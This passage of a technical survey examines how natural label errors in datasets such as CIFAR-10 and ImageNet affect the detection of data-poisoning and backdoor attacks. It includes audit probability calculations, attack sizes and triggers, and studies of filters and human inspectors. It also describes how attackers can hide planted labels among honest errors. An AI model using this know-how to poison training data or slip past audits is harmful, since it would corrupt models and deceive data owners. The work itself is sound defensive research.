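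Volkov and colleagues tested ten recent models against the new labels, and the results suggest that natural errors are concentrated in difficult images. The models were right 77% to 97% of the time on images with a single fitting label that matches the original, but only 36% to 46% of the time on images where the new label differs from the original. Some of the models were trained on ImageNet's own labels and might have learned its mistakes, but GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that the paper does not count among them, was also right on only 46% of the images where the labels differ. Some of the new labels may be wrong too. Still, an attacker who relabels ordinary, easily recognized photographs produces errors that differ from most natural ones, whatever the overall error rate.

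### Fresh human labels for CIFAR

CIFAR-10 was made carefully and has a low error rate. A company that buys labels from a crowdsourcing platform should expect a higher one. CIFAR-10N gives an idea of the label noise in which the colluding workers imagined by Jha and colleagues would have to hide their deliberate errors.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* created CIFAR-10N by collecting three new labels for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images from Mechanical Turk workers, paying a base rate of three cents per ten images. The researchers rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and did not use the known labels to screen out poor work. The paper treats CIFAR-10's original labels as correct. Each of the three sets of new labels disagreed with them on 17% to 18% of the images, and a majority vote lowered the error rate to 9.03%. At least one of the three new labels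 was wrong for 40.21% of the images.

The rate was higher still for CIFAR-100N, where one worker labeled each image. Of its labels, 40.20% named the wrong class out of 100, and 25.60% were wrong even about the broader group the class belongs to, such as a group of related animals. The new annotators made these mistakes, so the rates are not evidence that CIFAR's original labels are bad. But they suggest that a planted label would be among many more wrong labels in cheaply labeled data than in a standard benchmark.

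Many of those wrong labels still follow a pattern. In CIFAR-10N, people confused trucks with automobiles roughly 25% to 30% of the time, and animals mostly with other animals. Other confusions were rare. In CIFAR-100N, about 20% of the snakes and worms received each other's label, and most classes were confused with fewer than four others. For a few classes, including "streetcar" and "shrew", the most common label was wrong. An attacker who wants trucks classified as automobiles could quite easily hide deliberate mislabels among such errors. Ships labeled "bird" are a rarer error, although noisy enough annotators will produce some of those too.

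Three workers are too few to tell a mistake from an ambiguous image. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, about 51 for each, and published them as CIFAR-10H. They inserted obvious images as attention checks and excluded the 14 participants who did poorly on them. With this many answers, a careless click is easy to tell from real ambiguity. If about half the people see a cat and half see a dog, either label is defensible.

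Peterson and colleagues treat such splits as information about the image. When they trained models on the full spread of answers instead of single labels, average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. The answers also support the original labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used CIFAR-10H to score how uncertain each test image's label is, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. A second label would be plausible for some of the rest, but a clear photograph of a ship is unlikely to be among them.

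### Label checks with language models

Since 2024, several groups have used language models to look for wrong labels. The models need no training on the suspect dataset and can check every sample at little cost. They also make mistakes, so the fraction of labels that differ from a model's is a poor estimate of the dataset's error rate.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) studies four text datasets. Each sample pairs a source text with a second text, and the label records whether the second is consistent with the first. The researchers asked four language models about each sample, using four differently worded prompts, and averaged the answers. When the average contradicted the label, two of the researchers judged the sample without seeing the label or the models' answer, then discussed any disagreements. They did this for 160 samples from each dataset.

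| Dataset | Task | Models contradicted the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| MNBM | Summarization | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

One incorrect label marks two texts as inconsistent, although the source text calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016 and the second text says she is the nominee in 2016. When the models contradicted a label with more than 95% confidence, the label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. The researchers accepted every label that the models agreed with, so they missed any error that people and models share.

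These rates are much higher than those for IMDB or 20news. The tasks are harder, and people can disagree about whether a summary is loose or inconsistent. Error rates may also differ by language. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), which applies confident learning to Russian datasets on emotion, grammatical acceptability and whether one text follows from another, suggests that Russian's free word order and many homonyms make annotation errors more likely. Labeling what an individual writer thinks is also difficult, as in stance detection, where the annotator decides whether a writer favors or opposes something. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) combines manual relabeling with language models as judges for such data, and warns that a dataset with consistent labeling errors gives misleading results for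 any model tested on it.

*When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined the answers of four vision-language models with those of automatic label checkers, including the confident-learning software cleanlab. It found 38 wrong labels in CIFAR-10's test set, 552 in CIFAR-100's and 6,546, or 13%, in ImageNet's validation set. These results are close to the survey's 54 and 585 and to the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found by hand.

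The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Pang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, and the counts depend on that choice. The original label also gets a vote, and on CIFAR-10 that single vote is enough to pass the threshold, which favors keeping the label. Any one of the four models would have been of little use alone. On CIFAR-10, each agreed with human reviewers' labels on only 70% to 82% of images, so most of their disagreements with the original labels must have been mistaken.

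The same study counts missing labels separately from wrong ones and finds 1,325 images with missing labels in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's ten classes are mutually exclusive and its images usually show one object, so a second label mostly reflects uncertainty about what the object is. In CIFAR-100, a second label more often refers to a second object, such as a man in a picture labeled "forest".

Volkov and colleagues estimated errors in datasets derived from ImageNet by looking at images on which two models, GPT-5.4 and the image model SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On ImageNet itself, this shared answer contradicted the corrected labels 4.74% of the time, which measures how often the two models make the same mistake. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in much the same way, it contradicted the published labels 11.15% of the time. If the models are no worse on the newer images, the difference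 of 6.41 percentage points must come from wrong labels. Across the 6,801 ImageNetV2 images on which the models agreed, that makes at least 436 wrong labels in a dataset of 10,000.

Models and people seem to work best together. Volkov and colleagues report that, in an earlier case study, trained annotators re-examined difficult images on which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had disagreed with them. In about half the cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own, and in the other half they were right and the model was wrong.

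### Error rates in training sets

Most of these figures describe test sets, but attackers poison training sets. If the same people labeled both sets by the same procedure, similar error rates are a fair guess. That guess can fail, as it does for ImageNet. Its creators gathered the validation images up to three years after the training images, and although they tried to repeat the procedure, the contents shifted. The training images for "canoe" are mainly canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, whereas the validation images are all kayaks. An error rate measured on one set would be badly wrong for the other, so Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set.

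Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a public model that can classify images using only the class names, on the training and validation images. It agreed with 86.1% of the training labels and 84.6% of the validation labels. An unknown share of the disagreements are the model's own mistakes, but these results don't suggest that the training labels are much cleaner or much dirtier overall than the validation labels. OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the training images labeled "tiger cat" as tigers. Kisel and colleagues trust this as an estimate of how many really are tigers because the model recognized 99.2% of the images labeled "tiger".

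They also found more than 5,000 training images that are exact copies of other training images, nearly all labeled with different classes. If such an image contains only one object and the classes don't overlap, at least one of its labels must be wrong. These duplicates add well under one percent to the error rate in a training set of over a million images, but they are stronger evidence of error than a model's disagreement with a label.

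An earlier relabeling project, which Kisel and colleagues summarize, checked the training set by cross-validation and found that a model's predictions matched about 90% of the labels. Nobody reviewed the other 10%, so those mismatches include both label errors and model errors.

The 2021 survey also covers some training data. Three of its ten datasets (Amazon Reviews, QuickDraw and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 object categories) have no official test set, so Northcutt and colleagues examined all of each one. The error rates of 3.90% for Amazon Reviews, 10.12% for QuickDraw and 1.54% for Caltech-256 therefore apply to whatever part a developer trains on.

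Images whose labels come straight from the web are noisier. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* lists estimated label error rates of 20% for Food-101N, which has 310,000 food photographs, and 38% for Clothing1M, which has a million pictures of clothes. Each estimate is based on a subset whose labels someone verified. Researchers often use these datasets to study noisy labels, so their labels may well be worse than a company would normally accept. If a company does train on data like this, a few hundred extra wrong labels will hardly change the data's overall quality.

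The most relevant measurement for language models comes from *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, in which Zhu et al. found and corrected an average of 6.16% label errors in 11 datasets of comments and conversations. Developers can use this data to train a model to avoid harmful output. The sources include Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, and safety datasets from the AI company Anthropic and from Peking University. The errors matter for safety even without an attacker, because a model trained on an unsafe conversation labeled safe may learn to imitate it.

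Part of the 6.16% probably reflects disagreement about what is unsafe. People can identify a ship whatever their opinions, but they draw the line between a rude comment and a harmful one in different places. An attacker who marks borderline conversations as safe would be hard to tell from a tolerant annotator, while one who marks a plain request for violence as safe would stand out more. Distinguishing attackers from honest annotators is harder in preference data, where a label records which of two answers an annotator liked better, so a second annotator's disagreement does not by itself make the label an error.

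## What an audit can find and what it can infer

The error rates measured in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can be used to estimate how much natural errors would help an attacker. If an attacker planted 100 mislabeled samples in a training set of 50,000, or 0.2%, honest mistakes would add another 270 wrong labels at CIFAR-10's confirmed rate of 0.54%, or about 2,915 at ImageNet's rate of 5.83%. These counts are calculated for a hypothetical attack, not taken from a study.

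### The chance of seeing a poison

An auditor who checks 300 samples at random will see 0.6 poisons on average. Each poison has a 99.4% chance of staying out of the selection, so the probability of missing all 100 is about

$$\left(1-\frac{300}{50{,}000}\right)^{100}\approx 0.55$$

The auditor has to check about 1,500 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned sample. On average, those 1,500 will include only three of the 100 poisoned samples, so about 97 will remain in the dataset.

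The number of natural errors does not appear in this formula, so a random audit is equally likely to include a poisoned sample whether the dataset contains 270 natural errors or 2,915. Natural errors matter when a filter ranks the samples before inspection. Ranking can greatly improve the odds of seeing a poisoned sample, but natural errors can also rank near the top and displace poisoned ones.

The number of poisoned images matters much more. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on face recognition models trained on about 600,000 images. One attack added five slightly noisy copies of a photograph of one person, labeled with another person's name. In all ten trials, the model recognized new noisy copies of the photograph as the second person. An auditor checking images at random would need to check about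 270,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one of the five. Another attack added a picture of sunglasses to 57 faces and succeeded about 90% of the time. For the same chance of seeing one of those 57, the auditor would need to check about 31,000 images.

Label-only attacks are at the other extreme. The attack Dey and Islam studied changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, so an auditor who checks 100 labels at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one planted label. An attacker who needs this many can't count on them all going unseen, so the attack can stay hidden only if the auditor takes the planted labels for mistakes.

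### What one wrong label proves

In the invented dataset, poisons make up 100 of the 370 wrong labels (27%) at the low error rate and 100 of about 3,015 (3%) at the high rate. These shares assume that somebody has attacked the dataset, but an auditor doesn't know whether that has happened.

Suppose that attackers tamper with 1% of datasets, always by planting 100 samples, and that the natural error rate is the same in attacked and clean datasets. An auditor draws one sample at random and finds that its label is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the dataset was attacked is now

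$$\frac{0.01\times 370}{0.01\times 370+0.99\times 270}\approx 0.014$$

The wrong label has raised the auditor's suspicion from 1% to 1.4%. If the dataset had no natural errors, the 270 would be zero and the same wrong label would prove tampering. Natural errors therefore make a single wrong label very weak evidence of tampering, even in a carefully labeled dataset.

The result depends on which natural errors the auditor counts. Northcutt and colleagues found 18 clear mistakes in CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. At that rate, an auditor who ignores blurry and disputed images would expect 90 natural errors in 50,000 samples. If all 100 poisons are as obvious as a ship labeled "bird", they make up about half of the clear mistakes.

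| Natural errors in 50,000 samples | Number | Poisons as a share of wrong labels, if attacked | Chance that the dataset was attacked | Chance that this label was planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear mistakes at CIFAR-10's rate | 90 | 53% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| All confirmed errors at CIFAR-10's rate | 270 | 27% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Clear mistakes at ImageNet's rate | 1,428 | 7% | 1.1% | 0.07% |
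| All confirmed errors at ImageNet's rate | 2,915 | 3% | 1.0% | 0.03% |

Counting only clear mistakes helps, but the chance of an attack is still only about 2%. The 1% starting point is a guess, and someone with a reason to expect an attack should use a higher figure. At the low error rate, a wrong label multiplies the odds of an attack by 370/270, or about 1.4, whatever the starting point, so a 10% chance would rise to about 13%.

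Checking more samples doesn't help much if the auditor only counts errors. At the low rate, 300 random samples contain 1.6 wrong labels on average if the dataset is clean and 2.2 if it was attacked. An auditor who finds two should still put the chance of an attack at about 1%, and one who finds five should put it below 3%.

A larger attack should be easier to infer. With 1,500 planted labels and 270 honest mistakes, 300 random samples would contain about ten wrong labels. If the auditor knew the natural error rate was 0.54%, finding ten would make an attack of this size more than 99% likely. But ten errors in 300 is a rate of 3.3%, well within the range surveys have found in ordinary datasets. Without a reliable figure for the natural rate, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the annotators had been careless.

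The calculation also treats all wrong labels alike, but a person looking at the images would not. Two ships labeled "bird" with the same checkerboard in the corner are much stronger evidence than two unrelated mistakes. The auditor has to see at least two poisons to make this comparison, and the chance of that is about 12% with 300 random checks and about 80% with 1,500. On average, 1,500 samples would include about three poisons, along with about eight honest mistakes at the low error rate or 87 at the high rate. Three matching images are easy to spot among 11 wrong labels, but an auditor could easily miss a faint pattern among 90.

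### Removing poisons without recognizing them

An auditor who corrects every wrong label removes all 100 poisons without having to decide which wrong labels were deliberate. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* describes a method that doesn't require the auditor to see the data. It measures how each sample would change a trained model under its given label and under the closest other class. A model that has already fitted a wrong label hardly changes when it trains on that sample again, but the pattern of the small change still differs from that of a correct label. The data owner computes a short list of numbers for each sample and sends only those to the auditor, who returns an estimated error rate and a list of proposed corrections. If the method worked on triggered poisons, the auditor could correct every ship labeled "bird" but could not notice the trigger pattern in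 the corner of the images.

Natural errors can still protect poisons from this kind of cleaning by using up the reviewers' time. At the rates in the survey of test sets, confident learning would flag 1,375 images in the cleaner dataset and 5,440 in the noisier one. If it also flagged all 100 poisons, reviewers would have to check 1,475 images in the cleaner dataset and 5,540 in the noisier one. At the 67 seconds per image that the survey's experts needed, this would take about 27 hours and 103 hours, respectively.

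A reviewer who had time for only 1,475 images would finish the cleaner dataset and remove every poison. In the noisier dataset, that would cover about a quarter of the flagged images. If the reviewer took them in random order, about 73 poisons would remain, more than the 57 that were enough for the sunglasses attack. Noise only delays the removal of these poisons, though, and an organization that cares about the model can probably spare the other 76 hours of work. Reviewing all 50,000 images would take about 930 hours. A filter that fails to flag the poisons is a more serious problem, because all the extra hours of review would then go to honest mistakes.

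Automatic deletion saves reviewers' time but also removes clean data. On one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, Dey and Islam compared an audit that deleted 6% of the dataset with one called SPECTRE, which deleted 20% of every class. The attack had changed 3% of the labels, so at least half of the samples the first audit deleted had correct labels, as did at least 85% of those SPECTRE deleted.

### Too many errors in one place

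As Diochnos points out, an attacker chooses which samples to alter. In a conventional backdoor attack, all the planted samples carry the same label. An auditor might therefore learn more from where the errors are than from how many there are.

Suppose the invented dataset has ten classes of 5,000 samples and all 100 poisons are labeled "bird". At the low error rate, a complete count of the mislabeled images in that class would be expected to find 127, compared with 27 from natural errors alone. At the high rate, it would be expected to find 392 instead of 292. If natural errors were randomly distributed, their number in a class would usually vary by about 5 at the low rate and 17 at the high rate. An extra 100 errors would therefore stand out in both cases, though much less at the high rate.

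A random audit of 300 samples is far too small for this test. It would include about 30 images labeled "bird", with an average of 0.8 wrong labels among them instead of the 0.2 expected from natural errors alone. The auditor could instead check 300 samples from each class, or 3,000 in all. At the low natural error rate, the "bird" sample would contain between seven and eight errors, compared with one or two in each of the other classes, and the difference would be hard to overlook. At the high rate, it would contain about 24 errors, compared with 17 or 18 elsewhere, but at least one clean class would reach 24 by chance about half the time. The auditor would need about 1,000 samples from each class, or a fifth of the dataset in all, to make the excess reasonably clear at the high rate.

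Using a filter to find the errors takes less work, but the filter may miss more errors in some classes than in others. Its counts can be compared across classes only if it finds nearly all the errors. The errors that confident learning misses may be the deliberately mislabeled examples.

The test also assumes that natural errors are equally common in every class, but their frequency varies widely among ImageNet's weasel classes. Given differences like those, an error rate of 7.8% in one class and 5.8% in the others would be unremarkable. The auditor would need to know the usual rate for the attacked class, perhaps from an earlier batch labeled by people the auditor trusts. If the dataset was collected only once, the auditor may have nothing to compare that class's error rate with.

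Counting each pair of classes separately is more informative, because people rarely confuse ships with birds. Ten classes allow 90 combinations of true class and wrong label, so the 270 natural errors at the low rate average three per combination. A hundred ships labeled "bird" would be far above that average. An attacker can weaken this signal by taking images from all nine other classes, about 11 from each, or by imitating a common confusion, such as trucks labeled "automobile".

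Label-only attacks can be even more concentrated. When Dey and Islam directed their attack at dogs and cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 changed labels were on dog images and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". When they directed it at trucks and deer, 1,297 were on truck images and only 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". The attack doesn't require this concentration, because an algorithm picks the label changes that seem most useful, and most of them happen to involve the same two classes. A defense that searches for only one planted label would miss about a fifth of those in the truck attack.

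### Counting labels

An auditor would notice the dog and cat attack just by counting the labels, without finding any individual errors. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images in each class, but after the attack about 6,500 are labeled "cat" and 3,600 "dog". Counting might also reveal the 100 poisons in the invented example if the dataset was meant to be perfectly balanced, since there would be 5,100 images labeled "bird".

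Chen and colleagues concluded that this check does not work, because real datasets can be far from balanced before anyone attacks them. They took their face images from YouTube videos and discarded everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people. These people had close to 470 images each on average, but the number varied so much that the researchers had to draw equal numbers for each person to train their models properly. Adding 57 images for one person would not make that person's total unusual. The five images in their smallest attack would be even harder to notice.

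This observation is about the clean data. The researchers did not measure how often a label count would identify the attacked person. Their point also applies only when the defender has no idea how many images each person should have. A company that asked for 400 photographs of each employee could immediately notice 57 extra ones.

A second check ignored labels and removed the 5% of images that differed most from the average of the whole training set. It removed none of the planted images from the two attacks tested. A face with faint sunglasses blended in is still ordinary by that measure, and the evidence of tampering is the mismatch between the face and the name attached to it.

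### Planted patterns and natural ones

An auditor who finds a suspicious pattern still has to decide whether anyone put it there. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues from examples that the data cannot settle this without some assumption about what clean data or an attack looks like. In one, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images became more likely to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat. A detector that flagged the cats would be flagging correctly labeled images with an ordinary object in them.

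Some patterns work as triggers even though nobody planted them. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a normally trained model classify the whole image as "tennis ball". Research has also found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. An attacker could exploit either pattern without touching the training data, so there would be no poison for an audit to find.

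These examples are less of a problem for someone looking for wrong labels, because the cats with hats really are cats and the tennis balls are tennis balls. A person who sees a ship labeled "bird" knows what ships and birds look like, which is the kind of outside knowledge a detector needs, according to the argument. With that knowledge, the person can tell that the label is wrong, but not that somebody chose it on purpose.

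Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) later formally proved a related limit in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their setting, a detector must decide whether a dataset was poisoned. It is given every training sample and the exact probability distribution of clean data, but not the attacker's method of making poisons. If there are infinitely many possible samples, for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. If the number is finite, a reliable detector needs a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. CIFAR-10's small images allow $256^{3072}$ possibilities, so no real dataset is close to large enough.

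The theorem concerns a detector that must work against every attack, and the researchers stress that detectors can succeed in particular cases. The limit disappears if clean data could never contain anything the attacker plants, because a single planted sample would then reveal the attack. In a dataset without natural errors, a ship labeled "bird" would be enough. Honest mistakes make that label unlikely rather than impossible, which is also why they made one wrong label weaker evidence in the calculation above. If the defender knows how the attacker makes poisons, detection becomes an ordinary statistical test.

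*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* responds to its own argument by choosing an assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. To define its strength, the researchers consider models trained on random parts of the dataset that contain exactly $k$ images with the feature. Let $g(k)$ be how strongly these models favor the given label, on average, for other images with the same feature. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

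$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

An effective trigger must be a strong feature at some point, because a few poisoned examples take the model from ignoring the pattern to responding to it. The researchers argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defense would then have no reason to target the planted one instead.

They estimate strength with datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a model's output on one sample from which other samples were in its training set. Suppose that these predictions have an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, that there are $n$ training samples and $p$ poisons, and that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with $p$ examples by at least $\delta$. The paper proves that if

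$$\delta > 2pC\,\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4}$$

for some constant $C$, then the set of $p$ samples with the highest estimated strength is exactly the set of poisons. The proof doesn't involve the labels' correctness, so it covers mislabeled and correctly labeled poisons alike.

A defender can't apply this result directly, because the defender doesn't know how many poisoned samples there are and an exact search would take far too long. The researchers ran an approximate search for sets of ten different sizes, from 10 to 5,120 samples, and gave high scores to samples that kept turning up. They then deleted the 10% of the dataset with the highest scores, or 20% for one of the attacks, and trained a new model on the rest. Fitting the datamodels required training 100,000 small models for each attack, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

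They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones. The four with wrong labels gave these results:

| Attack | Share poisoned | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, after deletion | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.8% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 96.4% | 1.4% | 86.7% | 83.4% |
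| 3 | 1.5% | 50.5% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 99.2% | 2.3% | 86.2% | 84.6% |

The method also reduced the success rate of the four correctly labeled attacks to between 0.8% and 3.6%. The assumption about strength held at first in seven of the eight cases. The exception was attack 2, which had so many poisons that half of them were enough to teach the model the trigger. Adding one more therefore had almost no effect, which made the trigger look weak. The researchers fixed this by training on random 30% portions of the dataset instead of 50%, but a defender who doesn't know how many poisons there are might not know to do this.

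An older method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, worked just as well against mislabeled poisons. It relies on the assumption that poisoned samples do not help a model classify clean ones, which is reasonable when the poisons are, for example, ships labeled "bird". It reduced the success rates of all four such attacks in the table to below 1%, and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. It was much less effective against two of the attacks with correct labels, one of which still succeeded 26% of the time. This somewhat supports the traditional view that wrong labels make poisons easier to remove, although the comparison covers only a few attacks.

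Natural errors would probably do little to hide poisons from the datamodel method. Poisons support one another's labels through the shared trigger, which lets them pass confident learning's cross-validation, but the datamodel method is designed to detect this support. Unrelated honest mistakes share no feature, so they give each other little support. Systematic mistakes could give each other more, since the many tigers labeled "tiger cat" do have something in common. The experiments didn't vary the number of natural errors, and their smallest attack used 750 poisons, so they don't show how well the method would find 100 poisons in a noisier dataset.

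These results also provide little evidence about whether the method can recognize poisoning. In attack 1, the method deleted 5,000 samples to remove at most 750 poisons, so at least 85% of the deleted samples were not poisoned. All eight datasets were poisoned, and as the researchers used it, the method would also delete a tenth of a clean dataset. Pichler and colleagues criticize almost all backdoor defenses because researchers test them on poisoned models without reporting how often they raise false alarms on clean ones.

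Detectors that examine a finished model instead of its training data are known to raise false alarms. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) discusses "natural trojans", weaknesses that a clean model picks up from accidental correlations in its training data and that an attacker could exploit like planted ones. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that classes with unusually distinctive features can also set off a detector when the model has no backdoor. It proposes making the detector ignore a class's normal features while searching for a trigger. This should help with a checkerboard in the corner of a ship image, but less with a trigger that looks like a normal feature of the attacker's chosen class.

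## Experiments with human inspectors

Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and used a filter to choose which images to inspect. They base their claim that people would probably detect mislabeled poisons on this experiment. An auditor who checked 300 of the training images at random would see, on average, 0.6 of the poisons.

### Inspecting what a filter ranks highest

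The researchers trained the filter, a classifier, on 1,024 images they knew to be clean. They then computed its loss on every image in the poisoned training set. The loss is high when the classifier gives an image's label a low probability. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100 poisons, over thirty times as many as a random selection would. The classifier had never trained on the suspect data, so it could not have learned the trigger. Cross-validation fails because its classifiers do train on suspect data and learn the trigger from it.

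About 80 poisons ranked too low to be inspected. When Tsipras and colleagues reproduced the standard attack, 75 poisons made it very effective, so deleting only the 20 inspected poisons would probably leave a working backdoor. The inspection protects the model only if somebody realizes what those 20 images are and searches for the rest. The checkerboard they share should make that easy, but if the poisons had only wrong labels and no added pattern, an inspector could mistake the 20 for unrelated labeling errors.

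The other 280 or so images were unpoisoned, and the paper doesn't report how many of them had wrong labels. It shows the 20 highest-ranked images from a similar run with 75 poisons and notes that most high-loss images were "natural, non-poisoned inputs". "Natural" here means only that nobody had tampered with them. Many were probably labeled correctly but misclassified, since the classifier had learned from only about 100 images per class.

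As a rough estimate based on the error rates in CIFAR-10's test set, the training set would contain about 270 natural errors, 90 of them clear mistakes. If the filter ranked these as highly as the poisons, a fifth would be in the top 300, or 54 natural errors including 18 clear mistakes. An inspector would then see about as many obvious honest mistakes as planted ones. The filter was deliberately crude, and a public image model like the one Dey and Islam used might rank more of the poisons near the top, but it would probably rank more of the clear natural mistakes there too.

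The experiment shows that a simple filter can bring mislabeled poisons to an inspector's attention. It does not test whether an inspector would recognize them, because the researchers inspected the images themselves and knew what the trigger looked like.

### Inspectors from labeling companies

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 inspectors from three data labeling companies who did not know which images were poisoned. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. A different group of three inspectors checked each set. The inspectors saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and consistent with the label.

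| What the attack changes | Attacks tested | Inspectors | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | 8.3% |
| Label and image | 10 | 30 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | 15 | Over 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would catch about 10% of the poisons, so the inspectors did little better than chance on correctly labeled poisons. They caught about 90% of the mislabeled ones. For label-only poisons the figure was 91.67%, which corresponds to 275 correct decisions out of 300 by only three people.

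Adding a trigger to a mislabeled image did not make it easier to catch. The inspectors seem to have relied on the labels, which would also explain why they missed most of the correctly labeled poisons. This supports part of the traditional claim, namely that a person who sees a mislabeled image with its label will usually notice that something is wrong. However, an inspector who thought an annotator had been careless would have flagged the image too. The experiment therefore measures how many poisons an inspection would remove, but not how many the inspectors would have recognized as malicious.

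The researchers gave each label-only poison a random wrong class. They argue that poisons given the same wrong class every time would be no harder for people to detect, because people judge one image at a time. That seems doubtful if the attacker chooses similar classes. The annotators of CIFAR-10N often confused trucks with automobiles but rarely confused vehicles with animals. A random wrong label is the most similar class only about one time in nine, while an attacker who wants trucks classified as automobiles would use that label every time. Inspectors would probably miss more than 8.3% of those poisons, and perhaps fewer than 8.3% of ships labeled "bird".

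Natural errors can't account for most of the false alarms. Correctly flagging a natural error did count as a false alarm, because the scoring treated every unplanted image as clean. But the inspectors flagged an average of about 82 of the 900 clean images in each set, and 900 CIFAR-10 images should contain only about five natural errors at the confirmed rate. Even if the true rate is several times higher, most of the flagged images had acceptable labels. Many may have been hard to make out at 32 by 32 pixels, or the inspectors may have been overly suspicious.

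False alarms matter more when poisons are rare. In the study, an inspector checking label-only poisons would have flagged about 92 poisons and 82 clean images, so just over half of the flags would have been right. If the same people checked all 50,000 images in a dataset with 100 poisons, they would flag about 90 of the poisons and 4,560 other images. Deleting the flagged images would still remove most of the poisons, along with 9% of the rest of the data. But only one flagged image in 50 would be a poison, so the flags alone would give the auditor little reason to suspect an attack.

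An audit could also combine the answers of several inspectors, whereas the study averaged their individual error rates. If three people each missed 8.3% of the poisons independently, a majority vote would miss about 2%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an image that is too blurry for one person is probably too blurry for the others.

### Choosing images to trust

Zeng and colleagues ran the study because many defenses, like the filter that Tsipras and colleagues used, need a small set of images known to be clean. A developer whose data all comes from strangers has to pick this set out of the suspect data, and including even a few poisons can make a defense much less effective. One detector, which examines the frequencies in an image, found 99.95% of the poisons when it learned from 100 clean images, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was a poison. A method for removing backdoors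 from a model trained on traffic signs lowered the attack success rate from 97.4% to 12.6% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 81.8% when eight of the 1,000 were poisons.

Ordinary wrong labels did less damage, though the researchers tested them with only one defense, a method for training on noisy data. A fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, and the model's accuracy without the defense was 70.0%. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when 100 correctly labeled images guided training, and to 81.8% when 20 of those 100 labels were wrong. A developer used to natural errors might therefore tolerate a few mistakes in a trusted set, without realizing that a single poisoned example can disable a different defense.

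Zeng and colleagues conclude that human inspection is not precise enough to produce a clean trusted set, which is true at the poison rate they used. At that rate, if inspectors miss 10.8% of the poisons and reject 9.13% of the clean images, about 1.3% of the images they accept will be poisoned. A trusted set of 100 accepted images would then have about a 73% chance of containing at least one poison. If only 0.2% of the dataset were poisoned, the same inspectors would reduce that chance to about 2%. Inspection is therefore a much better way to build a trusted set when the attack is small, although a small attack is harder to discover.

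The researchers also tried five existing automated outlier-detection methods, using each to select the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images it ranked least suspicious. When a fifth of all labels were wrong at random, only two of the five selected fewer mislabeled images than a random choice would, and the better of those two selected a fifth as many. In the human study, the images that inspectors accepted contained about a tenth as many label-only poisons as a random choice would, although that test used a lower poison rate.

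The worst-performing method treats images with low loss early in training as suspicious, because networks tend to learn triggered poisons quickly. Images with ordinary wrong labels have high loss at that stage, so the method selected them as clean, and about 90% of the images it selected were mislabeled. A defender who uses this rule on a dataset with many natural label errors could end up with a trusted set made up largely of mislabeled images.

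Meta-Sift, the researchers' own method, looks for a division of the dataset where a model trained on one part does badly on the other. A model trained on clean images will have a high loss on ships labeled "bird", so the poisons should end up in the second part. Because trying every division would take too long, the method trains a small network to give each image a weight, repeats this with five models and randomly altered copies of the images, and keeps the images with the highest average weights.

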